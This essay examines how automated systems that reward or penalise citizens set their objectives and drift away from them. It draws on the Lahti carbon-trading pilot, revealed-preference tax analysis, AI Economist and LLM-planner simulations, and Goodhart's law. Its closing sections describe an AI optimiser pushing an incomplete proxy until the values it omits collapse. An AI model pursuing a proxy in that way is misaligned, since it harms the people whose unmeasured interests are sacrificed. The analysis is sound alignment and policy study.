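# Who controls the value function of an automated social-regulation system, and what keeps it from drifting

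## What is an automated social-regulation system, and what is its value function?

An automated social-regulation system measures what individuals do and automatically hands out rewards and penalties to steer a whole society towards some goal, such as cleaner air or fewer unpaid debts. No society-wide system of this kind exists, but partial versions are common. Ride-hailing companies drop drivers whose passengers rate them badly, lenders set interest rates by credit score, and some cities give people vouchers for taking the bus.

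Every such system needs a value function, a rule for judging which outcomes are better. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the term means a forecast of future reward, but here it means the objective itself. A thermostat has a very simple one: the closer the room is to 20 degrees, the better. No one has a rule that simple for a society, and whoever writes one makes a political choice. It therefore matters who can change the rule later and what keeps it from drifting in the meantime.

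### O'Reilly's proposal

The idea of governing by feedback is as old as cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control, but the version people now argue about comes from Tim O'Reilly, a Silicon Valley publisher and investor. In *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, his chapter in the 2013 collection *Beyond Transparency*, he complained that governments keep adding rules and seldom check whether they work. He wanted governments to regulate the way Google fights spam or a central bank manages the money supply. This requires a deep understanding of the desired outcome, real-time measurement of whether it is being achieved, and algorithms that adjust as new data arrive. His fourth requirement was a periodic, deeper check on whether the algorithms themselves are correct, which summaries of his proposal tend to omit.

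One of his examples was Uber, where passengers rate drivers and the company removes the bad ones. Another was a speed limit that changes with traffic and weather, since slowing cars is only a means to safe roads. He also proposed that laws state goals, rights and limits in terms broad enough to last, while regulators constantly update the detailed regulations, as programmers do with code. This partly answers the question of control, since legislators set the goal and technicians adjust everything beneath it, but it works only if those adjustments don't change the goal.

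In *Algorithmic regulation*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung defines the practice as decision-making that continually collects data and refines its own operations "to attain a pre-specified goal". The system doesn't refine the goal itself, which has to come from somewhere else. On Twitter in 2014, Tim McCormick asked O'Reilly whether "wicked problems", a term from a 1973 essay for problems whose definition is in dispute, rule out a deep understanding of the desired outcome, because people's values conflict. The objection is weak for the central-bank example, where the mandate is narrow and inflation can be measured, but stronger for "fairness" and "opportunity", which O'Reilly also listed among the outcomes a society should write into its laws.

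### The control loop

In *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, Nello Cristianini and Teresa Scantamburlo (2019) ask what machinery the proposal would need. They describe a feedback-control system, in which a controller observes the state of something, compares it with a target state and acts to reduce the difference. In the social version, the controller observes a population and acts on people's scores. A score is the number or list status that the system gives a person and ties to rewards or penalties.

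The Finnish city of Lahti built a small loop of this kind in 2020, a voluntary pilot that rewarded residents for low-emission travel. The pilot's final report, the City of Lahti's *CitiCAP*, and a shorter paper, *Motivating Citizens to Reduce Their Mobility Emissions Through Personal Carbon Trading*, give enough detail to trace the whole loop.

It starts with a target state, which in Lahti was an average 25% cut in travel emissions. The planners turned this into a weekly quota for each user, with a basic level of 17 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent and more for people who had mobility problems or lived far from services.

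The sensors were the phone's GPS and accelerometer. An app used them to estimate whether the phone's owner was walking, cycling, driving or on a bus, and combined the distance with an emission factor for that mode of travel. In tests the app was usually right more than 80% of the time, but about 40% of its estimates were for people who were not moving, so its accuracy on actual journeys was lower.

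The score was a running balance. Each week the system compared a user's recorded emissions with the quota, credited any shortfall at the going price and debited any excess. After four weeks it added up the results, and only a positive total counted. If *q* is the quota, *e* the recorded emissions in a given week and *p* that week's price per kilogram, then

reward = max(0, *p*₁(*q* − *e*₁) + *p*₂(*q* − *e*₂) + *p*₃(*q* − *e*₃) + *p*₄(*q* − *e*₄)).

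Someone with a quota of 17 kg who records 12, 15, 20 and 14 kg ends up 7 kg under in total. That earns her 70 cents in virtual euros at the base price of €0.10 per kilogram, or €5.25 at €0.75, the highest price the pilot reached. The score becomes an incentive because users could spend virtual euros on discounts in the app's marketplace. A user who ended up over quota owed nothing and started afresh.

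Her behavioural response is to cycle to work on Thursday. The phone records the ride, and the new measurement goes into the next comparison, which closes the loop.

Unlike a radiator controlled by a thermostat, people have a stake in how they are measured. Cristianini and Scantamburlo borrow the sociologists' word "reactivity" for the way people change their conduct because someone is measuring it. The whole scheme depends on reactivity, but people can also react by changing the data instead of their behaviour. In Lahti's closing survey, which only 47 people answered, 21% (about ten people) admitted that they had turned off the GPS, left the phone at home or falsely changed the recorded mode of travel. The city filled in average daily emissions for users who sent no data, which kept the market in balance but did not correct for car trips relabelled as bus rides.

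The pilot showed that a city can build the loop, but there is little evidence that it steered anyone. Raising the price had no visible effect on weekly emissions, and only 37% of users had noticed the higher prices. Users' emissions fell that autumn, but so did those of a reference group outside the trading scheme, though somewhat less, and the city thought the worsening pandemic was the most likely main cause. Other places have rewarded cleaner travel without setting up a carbon market. Cristianini and Scantamburlo's example is the Dutch city of Enschede, and *Effectiveness of incentives offered by mobile phone app to encourage cycling* describes an app that tracked travellers automatically and offered challenges with rewards to more than 6,000 people in Twente, the region around Enschede.

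### Goal, rule and effect

The stated goal of Lahti's system was lower emissions from travel, which is what most people would call its value function. No phone can measure that directly, so the designers used emissions estimated from recorded movement as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The coded scoring rule is the formula above, with its quotas and prices. What the system rewards in practice is distinct from both the goal and the rule, and one can find it only by looking at who gets paid and for what.

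In Lahti, the stated goal, the rule and the actual effect differed, and cheating was only part of the reason. According to the city's one-page summary, *Key results and conclusions*, the average "basic level" was 21 kg a week and the average quota, after individual allowances, was 19 kg. The basic level seems to mean what people emitted beforehand, though the summary does not say so explicitly. If so, the rule required a cut of about 10%, while the stated goal was 25%. The scheme also in effect rewarded people for how they already lived, since a participant without a car could earn virtual euros without changing anything. About 37% of the participants who answered the first survey had no car in the household, compared with 17% of Lahti residents.

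A scheme now running in Xiamen, in south-east China, awards carbon credit for walking and using public transport. The system records trips automatically, and users exchange the credit for travel tickets and shopping vouchers. *Xiamen: Riding the BRT Can Also Earn "Carbon Points"* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a report in the *Xiamen Daily*, lists the rates: 260 grams for a bus ride, 57.7 grams for a kilometre by metro, 68.6 grams for a kilometre by bus rapid transit, and 40 grams for a thousand steps. Because the bus credit is a flat rate, someone who rides one kilometre by ordinary bus earns 260 grams, while someone who walks it, in perhaps 1,300 steps, earns about 52. The scoring rule therefore treats a short bus ride as five times as good as a walk, though presumably nobody in Xiamen's government decided that it was.

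A system that awards points per trip also doesn't distinguish a journey that replaced a drive from one that would have happened anyway. Taipei's metro gives members points for riding. *Taipei Metro Hands Out Points to Cut Carbon* (Cheng, 2026) reports more than 2.03 million participations between October 2025 and June 2026 and a credited saving of about 12.9 million kg of carbon. Ridership over the period rose by about 1.9% from the year before, so much of the credited saving probably comes from people who already took the train.

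Cristianini and Scantamburlo judge a system's purpose by its observed effects rather than by intentions, quoting the cybernetician Stafford Beer's maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does". For questions of control, it is more useful to distinguish the goal, the rule and the effect, because different people may control each. A council can adopt a goal, a contractor can write the tariff, and the effect depends on how several hundred thousand commuters respond.

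### Why the participants are not in control

That last dependence does not mean that the commuters run the system between them, as Cristianini and Scantamburlo explain. They define a social machine as a machine in which some of the parts are people, called participants. Assembly lines and post offices are social machines in which managers tell each person what to do. Other social machines work without instructions. In the ESP game, an online guessing game, two strangers look at the same picture and score points when they choose the same word for it. The players want points and need not know that the game's purpose is to label pictures. Cristianini and Scantamburlo cite an estimate that 5,000 players could label more than 400 million pictures in a month.

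An autonomous social machine is a goal-driven system made of software and human participants, in which no participant controls the whole. YouTube's recommendation system is a standard example. Viewers supply the signals it learns from, but each viewer sees only a few options at a time, contributes a small share of the data and wants something other than what the system maximises. Similarly, a Lahti resident could lower her own emissions but had little influence over the price of allowances or the emission factor for buses. By one assessment, China's social credit system did not qualify in 2019, because at national level it put people on or off lists without scoring them, and no algorithm generated its incentives automatically.

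A system can be "autonomous" in this sense and still be under someone's control. Automated incentives can, in the paper's words, shift power and control "to the locus of the reward function". In an ordinary bureaucracy, inspectors, clerks and judges share the power to steer conduct, applying a rule one case at a time and sometimes bending it. Software applies the rule to everyone at once without that discretion, so one edit to the formula changes every participant's incentives. If Xiamen halved the credit for bus rides tonight, every bus passenger in the scheme would have less reason to take the bus tomorrow, and no official would have to persuade or order anyone.

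The person who makes the edit may well work for the operator, which runs the system from day to day but is not always entitled to set its goal. In Xiamen, a company runs the app, while the scoring factors come from a published municipal methodology. In Lahti, the city led the project with European Union money, a university devised the trading model, three companies supplied the software, and residents chose, in a survey that 304 people answered, how allowances would be shared out. Even in a pilot with a few hundred active users, it takes some effort to identify who set the value function.

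### Drift

Cristianini and Scantamburlo point out that a proxy that tracks the goal well today may track it badly later, because the society it measures keeps changing. People may then have to behave in ways that benefit nobody in order to keep their scores up. The problem is worse when the reward is relative. Suppose a city gives a bonus to the lowest-emitting tenth of travellers. As people adapt, the threshold moves, and conduct that earned the bonus in March no longer earns it in June, even though nobody has changed the code. They call this a "drifting value function" and cite their own profession, where rewards for publication counts led many academics to put quantity before quality. They ask, but do not answer, "who will be in charge of changing the overall value function?" and "what kind of safeguard measures do we need to avoid undesired drift".

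From here on, "drift" means that what the system rewards in practice moves away from what the authorised body adopted. A council that debates its travel scheme and votes for a new target has revised the value function, which does not count as drift.

Drift can happen when the rule stays the same but the world changes. A tariff that charges every car kilometre at a petrol engine's emission rate makes sense until most cars are electric, after which it penalises driving itself. The pandemic caused a similar problem in Lahti within a few weeks, when a scheme meant to get people out of their cars would also have paid them for staying at home.

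People's values can change too. If the score depends on passengers' ratings, a change in what passengers like changes what the system rewards. If the score uses sensors instead, the rule stays the same while people's values change. This case fits the definition less neatly, but it leaves the same gap between the system and the people it serves. Cristianini and Scantamburlo add that people may internalise their scores and come to judge themselves and others by them. The system would then be helping to produce the values that people might later use to check it.

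Someone can also change the rule through ordinary updates. O'Reilly wanted regulators to update their code constantly, but he also warned of "mission creep", in which data collected for one purpose are used for another. To prevent this, he proposed strict safeguards on any use of the data beyond the original purpose. Separately, he wanted governments to measure how well such systems serve their original, clearly specified goal, as well as whether people comply with the current rules. Xiamen's operator plans to add household waste sorting and park-and-ride trips to the app, and later green consumption. Each addition needs its own figure in grams, which determines how much that kind of good conduct is worth relative to others.

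## How can anyone tell what the system is really optimising?

Xiamen's published list of credits shows fairly directly what the scheme rewards. Most systems' objectives are harder to identify because their rules interact, people respond in ways the designers did not plan, and the stated goal can stay the same for years while the effects change. Detecting drift therefore requires inferring a system's revealed utility function, which is the objective that would explain its actual behaviour, whatever its official aim.

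### Beer's principle

The bluntest way to tell what a system is optimising is to apply Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does (POSIWID). Cristianini and Scantamburlo take it so literally that they call it "pointless" to distinguish a control system's intended consequences from its unintended ones. Banks adopted credit scores to speed up lending decisions, but borrowers changed their habits to protect their scores, so on this view regulating consumers is part of credit scoring's purpose. University rankings were meant to hold universities to account, but universities hired "ranking managers" and bent their internal rules to rise in the rankings, and prestige became the goal of the whole system.

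The maxim is useful for systems whose participants all want something different from what the system produces. An eBay auction tends to find the buyer who will pay the most, although each bidder would rather pay little and keep her limit private. An observer would not learn this by asking the bidders what they want or by reading the company's mission statement.

Taken literally, though, the maxim makes every side effect a purpose. An app that tracks its owner's location all day drains the phone's battery, but that was not why Lahti set up a carbon market. If all effects count equally, an observer cannot tell whether a system has changed its aim or has always had an unfortunate by-product.

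Control theory suggests that we can distinguish a system's goal from its side effects by disturbing the system and seeing what it corrects. If someone opens a window, a thermostat burns more gas to restore the temperature and never lets the room go cold to save gas, so the temperature is its goal and burning gas is only the means. This test gives a different picture of credit scoring from the one Cristianini and Scantamburlo describe. If borrowers stopped caring about their scores, a lender that only wanted to predict defaults would have no reason to change the formula to win back their attention. For that lender, the effect on consumers' habits is a side effect, though a large one. A government that used the same scores to make people thriftier would have to respond.

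The distinction matters less once the operator knows about a side effect and could easily remove it. If the operator leaves the effect in place for years, it has decided that the effect isn't worth fixing, and that decision is evidence about its priorities.

### Inferring weights from choices

Economists call this kind of inference "revealed preference". If a commuter pays €4 for a train that is twenty minutes faster than a free bus, she values those twenty minutes at €4 or more. Her choice is informative because she gave something up. For a system that takes from some people and gives to others, the equivalent evidence is how much loss to one group it accepts for a given gain to another.

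Suppose a city charges drivers, group A, and passes the money to bus passengers, group B. Some of it goes on administration, and some never arrives because drivers change their behaviour to avoid the charge. Of the last unit that the scheme takes from A, 0.6 reaches B. The city could raise the charge further and decides not to. If it has stopped at the point that suits it best, the last unit lost by A must matter exactly as much as the 0.6 gained by B. Writing *g* for the weight of each group,

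1 × *g*(A) = 0.6 × *g*(B), so *g*(B) / *g*(A) = 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67.

A unit of money held by a bus passenger counts for 1.67 times as much as one held by a driver. Over the next few years officials raise the charge in small steps and drivers find more ways to avoid it, until only 0.4 of the last unit taken from drivers reaches passengers. The implied weight in the revealed function is now 1 / 0.4, or 2.5, which is half as much again, while the council's resolution on "fairer access to transport" hasn't changed. The council voted for neither weight, because it set a goal without a rate for trading drivers' losses against passengers' gains, and that left the operator to choose one.

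The calculation must use the share that arrives from the last unit, which may be much lower than the average share. It also assumes that the city was free to raise the charge further. If a national law capped the charge at the first level, the city might have wanted a higher one, so we could conclude only that bus passengers counted for at least 1.67 times as much.

### The inverse-optimum method

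Public economists apply the same reasoning to whole tax systems. In the usual theory of optimal taxation, which James Mirrlees developed in 1971, they start from a social welfare function (a rule for adding up people's wellbeing) and work out the best tax schedule. In *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences* (2008), Bourguignon and Spadaro instead start from the existing tax schedule and ask which social welfare function would make it the best.

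Their argument rests on a thought experiment. The government raises the tax bill by a small, equal amount for everyone who earns more than some income *Y*. Those people pay more. People who earn about *Y* work a little less, because they now keep less of the next euro, and the government loses some revenue from them. It shares out whatever remains equally among the whole population. If the existing schedule is already the best one by the government's own lights, this change must leave welfare the same, wherever *Y* is. For each euro of the increase, that gives the first-order condition

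(1 − *F*) × *S* = (1 − *F*) − [*t* / (1 − *t*)] × [*ε* / (1 + *ε*)] × *w* × *f*.

Here *F* is the share of people who earn less than *Y*, so 1 − *F* is the share who pay the increase. *S* is the average weight of those payers, on a scale where the whole population averages 1. The marginal tax rate at *Y* is *t*, and *ε* is the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage by which people work more when their take-home pay per hour rises by 1%. The hourly productivity of someone who earns *Y* is *w*, and *f* measures how many people have about that productivity.

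The left side is the welfare that the payers lose. The right side is the revenue left over after people have reacted. Everything on the right is a matter of fact, at least in principle, so an economist who has the tax tables, the distribution of incomes and an estimate of *ε* can solve for *S*:

*S* = 1 − [*t* / (1 − *t*)] × [*ε* / (1 + *ε*)] × [*w* × *f* / (1 − *F*)].

*S* corresponds to the 0.6 in the bus example. If the government gains only 60 cents from each extra euro of tax on high earners once they react, and it raises the tax no further, high earners count on average for 0.6 times as much as the average person.

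### Dutch party programmes

The Netherlands offers unusually good material for this method. Before each national election since 1986, CPB, the official but non-partisan bureau for economic analysis, has estimated how the parties' programmes would affect budgets, jobs and incomes. Parties take part voluntarily and submit detailed plans. *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) uses the plans for the 2002 election, combined with data on 29,229 employees, to infer how much weight four parties gave to people at each level of income. It extends the condition above to allow for people who stop working altogether, and assumes the same responses to taxes that CPB used to assess the plans.

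The Socialist Party proposed a 72% tax rate on income above €213,358, while the conservative-liberal VVD wanted to cut the existing top rate by three percentage points. As expected, left-wing parties gave more weight to the poor and less to the rich than right-wing parties did. But the differences in weights were small, and every party's weights stayed close to those implied by the existing tax system.

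All four parties also gave more weight to people on middle incomes than to the poor. Under the existing system, the weights rose with income up to about the 25th percentile of earners, then stayed roughly level up to the middle. This pattern conflicts with standard welfare theory, which assumes that an extra euro does more good the poorer its recipient. The weights for the highest earners were close to zero or slightly below. A weight of zero means that the government raises as much tax as it can from a group without considering what the group loses.

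Jacobs and colleagues use the term "political weights" because a party's plan reflects its ideals, its pursuit of votes and its hopes of joining a coalition, and their method cannot separate these. Dutch parties could have favoured the middle class because it has many voters, even if every party leader cared most about the poor. Although the weights matter more than the motives to people living under the tax system, anyone who wants to change the weights needs to understand the motives, because persuading a politician who already agrees will achieve nothing.

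The method can also show whether a system's weights change over time. Dutch marginal tax rates barely changed between 2001 and 2011, through five general elections and six governments, which suggests that the weights barely changed either. The weights differ more between countries. According to earlier work reviewed by Jacobs and colleagues, people on top incomes have counted for almost as much as those on average incomes in the United States since the Reagan administration, whereas in Denmark and France, as in the Netherlands, their weight was slightly negative. *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences in Europe and the US* applies a version of the method to 17 European Union countries and the United States and finds that the weights mostly pass basic consistency checks, except those for the working poor in some countries.

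### Why the inference is not unique

Those negative weights depend on an assumption about how people react to taxes. For example, the marginal tax rate on high incomes might be 50%, and the last term in the formula for *S*, which describes how quickly incomes thin out towards the top, might be 3, a realistic value. If *ε* is 0.5, *S* is then zero, and the rich count for nothing. With the same tax rate and incomes but an *ε* of 0.1, *S* is about 0.73, and the rich count for nearly three-quarters as much as the average person.

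Bourguignon and Spadaro ran into this problem in French data from 1995. When they counted health-insurance contributions as taxes and set *ε* at 0.5, the weights of the best-paid 5% of single workers were negative. A government with such weights would count it as a gain if those people lost money, even if nobody received it. With *ε* at 0.1, all the weights were positive. The change to negative weights came at an *ε* of about 0.35, well inside the range of published estimates, or about 0.75 when they left out the health contributions. The values they inferred for the French state therefore depended on a disputed estimate of *ε* and on what they counted as part of the system.

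Bourguignon and Spadaro prove that, under mild conditions, assuming a low enough elasticity gives any tax system weights that are nowhere negative. They also cite Philippe Choné and Guy Laroque, who varied the assumed distribution of abilities instead and showed that, for any tax schedule, some distribution makes it ideal for a government that cares only about the worst off. That distribution may be far-fetched, and Choné and Laroque did not check it against data, but their result shows that a tax schedule alone is little evidence of what a government is optimising.

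An observer also can't distinguish mistakes from preferences from the flows of money alone. In the bus example, suppose the officials are working from old figures and believe that 0.6 of the last unit still reaches the passengers, when only 0.4 does. They still hold to a weight of 1.67, but an observer who measures the flows correctly will infer 2.5. If the observer is right about their values, the council should reconsider their mandate. If they are misinformed, it should send them better data.

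Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer from a record of behaviour the reward that the behaviour would maximise, but many rewards can fit the same record. A reward that is the same whatever happens fits every record, since no action could then do better than any other. Even after excluding such trivial answers, the analyst has to assume something about how competent the agent is. A long series of lost chess games could come from a bad player who wants to win or a superb player who wants to lose. The moves alone would not settle which, but we favour the first explanation because we know that chess players usually want to win.

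The method can still help detect drift, because comparisons between weights are often more reliable than the weights themselves. If the observer in the bus example puts the share that arrives a tenth too high in both periods, both weights will be wrong, but the increase of a half between them will be right. Similarly, when Jacobs and colleagues varied the elasticities, the weights always rose from the poor to the middle, but the negative weights at the top disappeared if top earners were assumed to respond less to taxes. An error that changes over time, such as the officials' outdated figure, can still be mistaken for a change in values.

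An operator could also reduce the uncertainty by varying the rewards for randomly chosen groups and recording what each group does. An independent auditor could ask for the results. In a pilot as small as Lahti's, where higher prices had no visible effect, an analyst would have had almost no evidence for estimating *ε*.

### Planners with a written objective

This investigation would seem unnecessary if the objective were written in the program's code. No government has let such a program set its tax rates, but researchers have built several in simulation. The best known is the AI Economist, which a team based mainly at the software company Salesforce developed between 2020 and 2022.

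The simulation has two levels. On the lower level, simulated workers move around a small map, gather wood and stone, trade with one another and build houses for money. Each learns by trial and error to maximise its own utility, which rises with after-tax income, though by less for each extra coin, and falls with how much it works. On the upper level, a planner sets the income-tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and shares out the revenue equally. The planner also learns by trial and error, and its reward is social welfare. Training is unstable because each level keeps changing the conditions the other faces, so the designers let the workers practise under random taxes before the planner started learning.

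Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, tried two definitions of social welfare. One was an average of the workers' utilities that gave more weight to those with low incomes. The other was simply

social welfare = equality × productivity.

They compared the planner with a free market, a simplified version of US federal income tax, and a formula for optimal tax rates by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In a one-step economy that satisfied the formula's assumptions, the planner set almost the same rates as the formula. In the more complex world with four workers, it beat the Saez rates by 8% on the first definition of welfare and by 12% on the second. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

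The ranking of the other tax systems depended on the definition. The Saez rates always scored higher than the US rates on weighted utility, but the US rates often scored higher on equality times productivity. The planner scored highest on both measures because each time it had been trained on the measure the researchers used to judge it. The experiment therefore can't help anyone choose between the two definitions, and whoever chooses largely decides which tax system ranks highest.

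The simulation also provides a rare check on the inverse method, because the planner's objective is known. With four workers, the planner settled on similar tax rates under both definitions of welfare, so an outsider who saw only the rates would have had trouble telling which objective had produced them. With ten workers, the two sets of rates diverged. Even in this small world, a standard regression put the elasticity at about 0.87, while the Saez formula gave the best results with a value of around 3, largely because the workers traded with one another and one worker's reaction changed the others' incomes. An analyst who used 0.87 to interpret those best-performing Saez rates would underestimate how much whoever set them cared about redistribution.

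Zheng and colleagues could offer no intuitive explanation of why the planner chose the rates it did, even though its objective was readable. The percentages also don't carry over to a real country. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the results of the version published in 2022 assume people respond only in the ways the simulation allows. The simulated workers discovered one form of tax avoidance, shifting income between years to benefit from low rates, but they could not emigrate or vote the planner out. An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), included a test with people who played for money online. The planner had improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over Saez with simulated workers, but with people it did only about as well as Saez on that trade-off, though it scored higher on income-weighted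 welfare. The designers described their results as a first step that was not ready for real policy, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), also declines to endorse such use.

Later simulations replaced these purpose-trained programs with language models. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, gave 100 simulated workers incomes modelled on US census data and short biographies, such as a teacher who values public services or an entrepreneur who resents taxes. A language model plays each worker and decides how many hours to work. Another instance of the model acts as the planner and adjusts the tax rates once a simulated year. The planner's objective is the sum of each worker's utility divided by that worker's income before tax:

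social welfare = *u*₁/*z*₁ + *u*₂/*z*₂ + … + *u*₁₀₀/*z*₁₀₀.

The planner raised this figure by 93% compared with actual US federal rates. The researchers also searched for improvements around the planner's solution and found a Saez-style schedule that raised it by 114%. This tuned Saez schedule outperformed the planner in the paper's direct comparisons, although the abstract presents the planner as an improvement on Saez.

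Part of the formula depends on the language model's judgement, even though the formula looks complete. In the version that produced these figures, the model plays each worker, and a worker loses a large amount of utility whenever the model's output is that the worker is dissatisfied with the taxes. In one example, an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 is satisfied because he keeps 68 cents of his next dollar. A different model might have made him dissatisfied, and the same formula would then have given a different level of "welfare" for the same tax rates.

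Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office and held their own utility at around 8,000, while the third worker's was about a quarter lower. Anyone inferring the weights from that outcome would probably conclude that the third worker counted for less, although the welfare formula contains no such rule.

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) went further and left the objective out of the planner's instructions. A language model sets tax rates for 50 simulated households over 120 months. It receives the households' incomes and wealth and recent figures for productivity and equality, and the researchers prompt it to build the society "that you consider best". They scored the results by multiplying equality by productivity, and in the long run the model's rates scored higher than the Saez rates, the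 US rates and a free market. Inflation under the model's rates was about 8%, higher than under the Saez rates, but the score did not include inflation.

Wang and colleagues had to infer what this planner was pursuing from what it did. They report that it put equality first but accepted less of it when productivity fell sharply. This revealed preference is ambiguous evidence of the planner's aims, and it comes from one particular language model. Other models achieved broadly similar scores, but different aims can produce similar scores, so replacing the model could change the planner's value function even if its instructions stayed the same.

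## How does the system drift when nobody changes its value function?

Even if a council passes a rule and leaves the code unchanged for ten years, and people's values stay the same, the system may end up rewarding something the council never adopted. People find easier ways to raise their scores. Some rules base their standard on what other people do, so the standard shifts as their behavior changes. Scores also affect people's lives, which changes the data used for the next scores.

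### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials rely on it to control something. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more a society relies on a social indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor.

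Campbell pointed to American police departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Some officers delayed recording a complaint until they had solved the case, which distorted only the statistic. Others offered a burglar a lighter sentence if he confessed to a list of earlier burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. This raised the clearance rate but also undermined justice by letting a guilty man off lightly and closing cases in which someone else was the thief.

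Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy and a goal can come apart. *Regressional* Goodhart needs no misconduct at all. The proxy *M* equals the goal *G* plus some random error:

*M* = *G* + noise.

Suppose a city gives a prize for the most steps in a month. The winner is probably a keen walker, but she probably also owns a phone that overcounts, because both raise *M*. If real differences in walking and errors in counting are equally large, and both follow a bell curve, someone who records 40% more steps than average has probably walked only about 20% more. Every inexact proxy has this flaw from the first day, so it is a reason to discount high scores but does not in itself cause drift.

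The size of the problem depends on how often very large errors occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the error distribution, which describes these large errors, determines which form applies. If phones never miscount by much, the people at the top of the table do walk a lot. But if a few phones record twenty times too many steps, their owners take the top places, and a stricter contest makes their win more certain.

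*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy reaches values that nobody had seen when the designers chose it. A designer who studies people taking between 3,000 and 12,000 steps a day may correctly find that more steps go with better health, but she can infer little from this about someone who takes 40,000 to win a voucher. *Causal* Goodhart comes from the regulator's own intervention. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model may be perfect, but enough windmills in one place will slow the wind.

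Xiamen's tariff could have a similar effect. Before the city offered any credit, most bus trips may have replaced car or taxi trips. Once a short bus ride earns five times as much as walking the same distance, some of the extra bus trips will replace walks, and the average bus trip will cut emissions by less.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people began breeding cobras to collect it. This variant is the most likely to produce drift in a social-regulation system, because the system works by giving people a reason to care about the proxy, and people keep learning after the rule stops changing.

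### When gaming gets cheaper

A small model shows how this learning can change what a fixed rule rewards. A commuter chooses an amount of real quality *q*, such as kilometres that she really cycles instead of driving, and an amount of gaming *g*, such as kilometres that she fakes. The system sees only the total and pays her *b* for each unit. Both kinds of effort cost her something, and *k* measures how costly gaming is compared with the real thing. She maximises

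*b*(*q* + *g*) − *q*²/2 − *k* *g*²/2.

One more unit of real quality costs her *q*, so she stops at *q* = *b*. One more unit of gaming costs her *kg*, so she stops at *g* = *b*/*k*. The net effect on society is the benefit, *q*, minus the cost of both kinds of effort. The payment drops out because it only moves money from the city to the commuter.

Now set *b* at 1 and suppose that someone releases an app for faking bicycle trips, which cuts *k* from 4 to 0.25.

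| | Gaming is costly (*k* = 4) | Gaming is cheap (*k* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Real quality | 1 | 1 |
| Gaming | 0.25 | 4 |
| Score | 1.25 | 5 |
| Share of the reward earned by real quality | 80% | 20% |
| Net welfare | 0.375 | −1.5 |

The score has quadrupled, but the amount of real cycling has not changed. An operator who looks only at scores will report a great success. The formula still pays 1 per unit, but four-fifths of the money now rewards faking, so the system has drifted. With no scheme, *q*, *g* and net welfare would all be zero, so the scheme did some good while gaming was hard and does net harm once gaming is easy.

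In the model, welfare is highest when *b* equals *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 0.8 when gaming is hard and 0.2 when it is easy. A well-informed operator would therefore cut the reward from 1 to 0.2 after the app appears. Welfare would rise from −1.5 to 0.1, but the average score would fall from 5 to 1 and real cycling would fall to 0.2, which few officials would want to report to a council.

The model understates the harm from faking in one way and overstates it in another. It treats faking as taking no time away from cycling, so real quality holds steady, but in practice time spent faking often leaves less time for cycling. The model also sets no limit on how much anyone can fake. A real operator would notice a commuter who reported cycling 900 kilometres in a day, and that would limit some of the waste.

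People also differ in how easily they can cheat. If only some commuters know about the app, two people who cycle the same distance will score 5 and 1.25, and the system will rate one as four times as good a citizen as the other.

### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also do harm when nobody cheats, if it omits something that people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a machine that works for a person who cares about several attributes of the world but has given it an objective that covers only some of them. In their example, a company recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue (*A*), the quality of engagement (*B*), the diversity of content (*C*) and the community's wellbeing (*D*). Overall utility is the sum of the four. Users' limited attention means that

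*A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² ≤ 100.

Suppose a service's value is the sum of its revenue, engagement, diversity and wellbeing, and the best possible result is 5 of each, a total of 20. Diversity and wellbeing are hard to measure, so the designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement, as a proxy for the total. The service starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement and about 6.8 each of diversity and wellbeing, for a total of 17.6. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total at first rises to 20, and anyone who checks at that point will find that the proxy works well. But the system can still increase revenue and engagement, so it continues. It ends with about 7.1 of each, no diversity or wellbeing, and a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

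Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. They assume that people want more of every attribute, that resources are limited, and that the machine keeps going until the proxy is as high as possible. They also assume compactness, which means roughly that, for any chosen level of utility, moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns usually ensure this, because each extra unit of revenue is worth less while the diversity given up for it is worth more.

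Under these assumptions, optimising any proxy that leaves something out will eventually bring utility down to or below any given level, however low, provided at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every method of optimisation. The compactness condition is also necessary. Without it, there is at least one incomplete proxy that the machine could optimise forever while utility kept returning to a tolerable level.

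The risk to a city depends mainly on how far the omitted attributes can fall. In the example, the loss stops at 14.1 because diversity and wellbeing cannot go below zero. Losses from a travel scheme are also limited, because a commuter will usually give up a voucher if earning it means she must stop visiting her mother. The theorem is more worrying for systems that people cannot ignore, such as one that decides who may rent a flat. The theorem also describes only the end of the process, so it cannot be used to estimate how long the good period lasts.

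One remedy would be to prevent the machine from affecting anything outside the proxy. Any gain in the proxy would then be a real gain. But the designers would have to protect many things they had not thought of.

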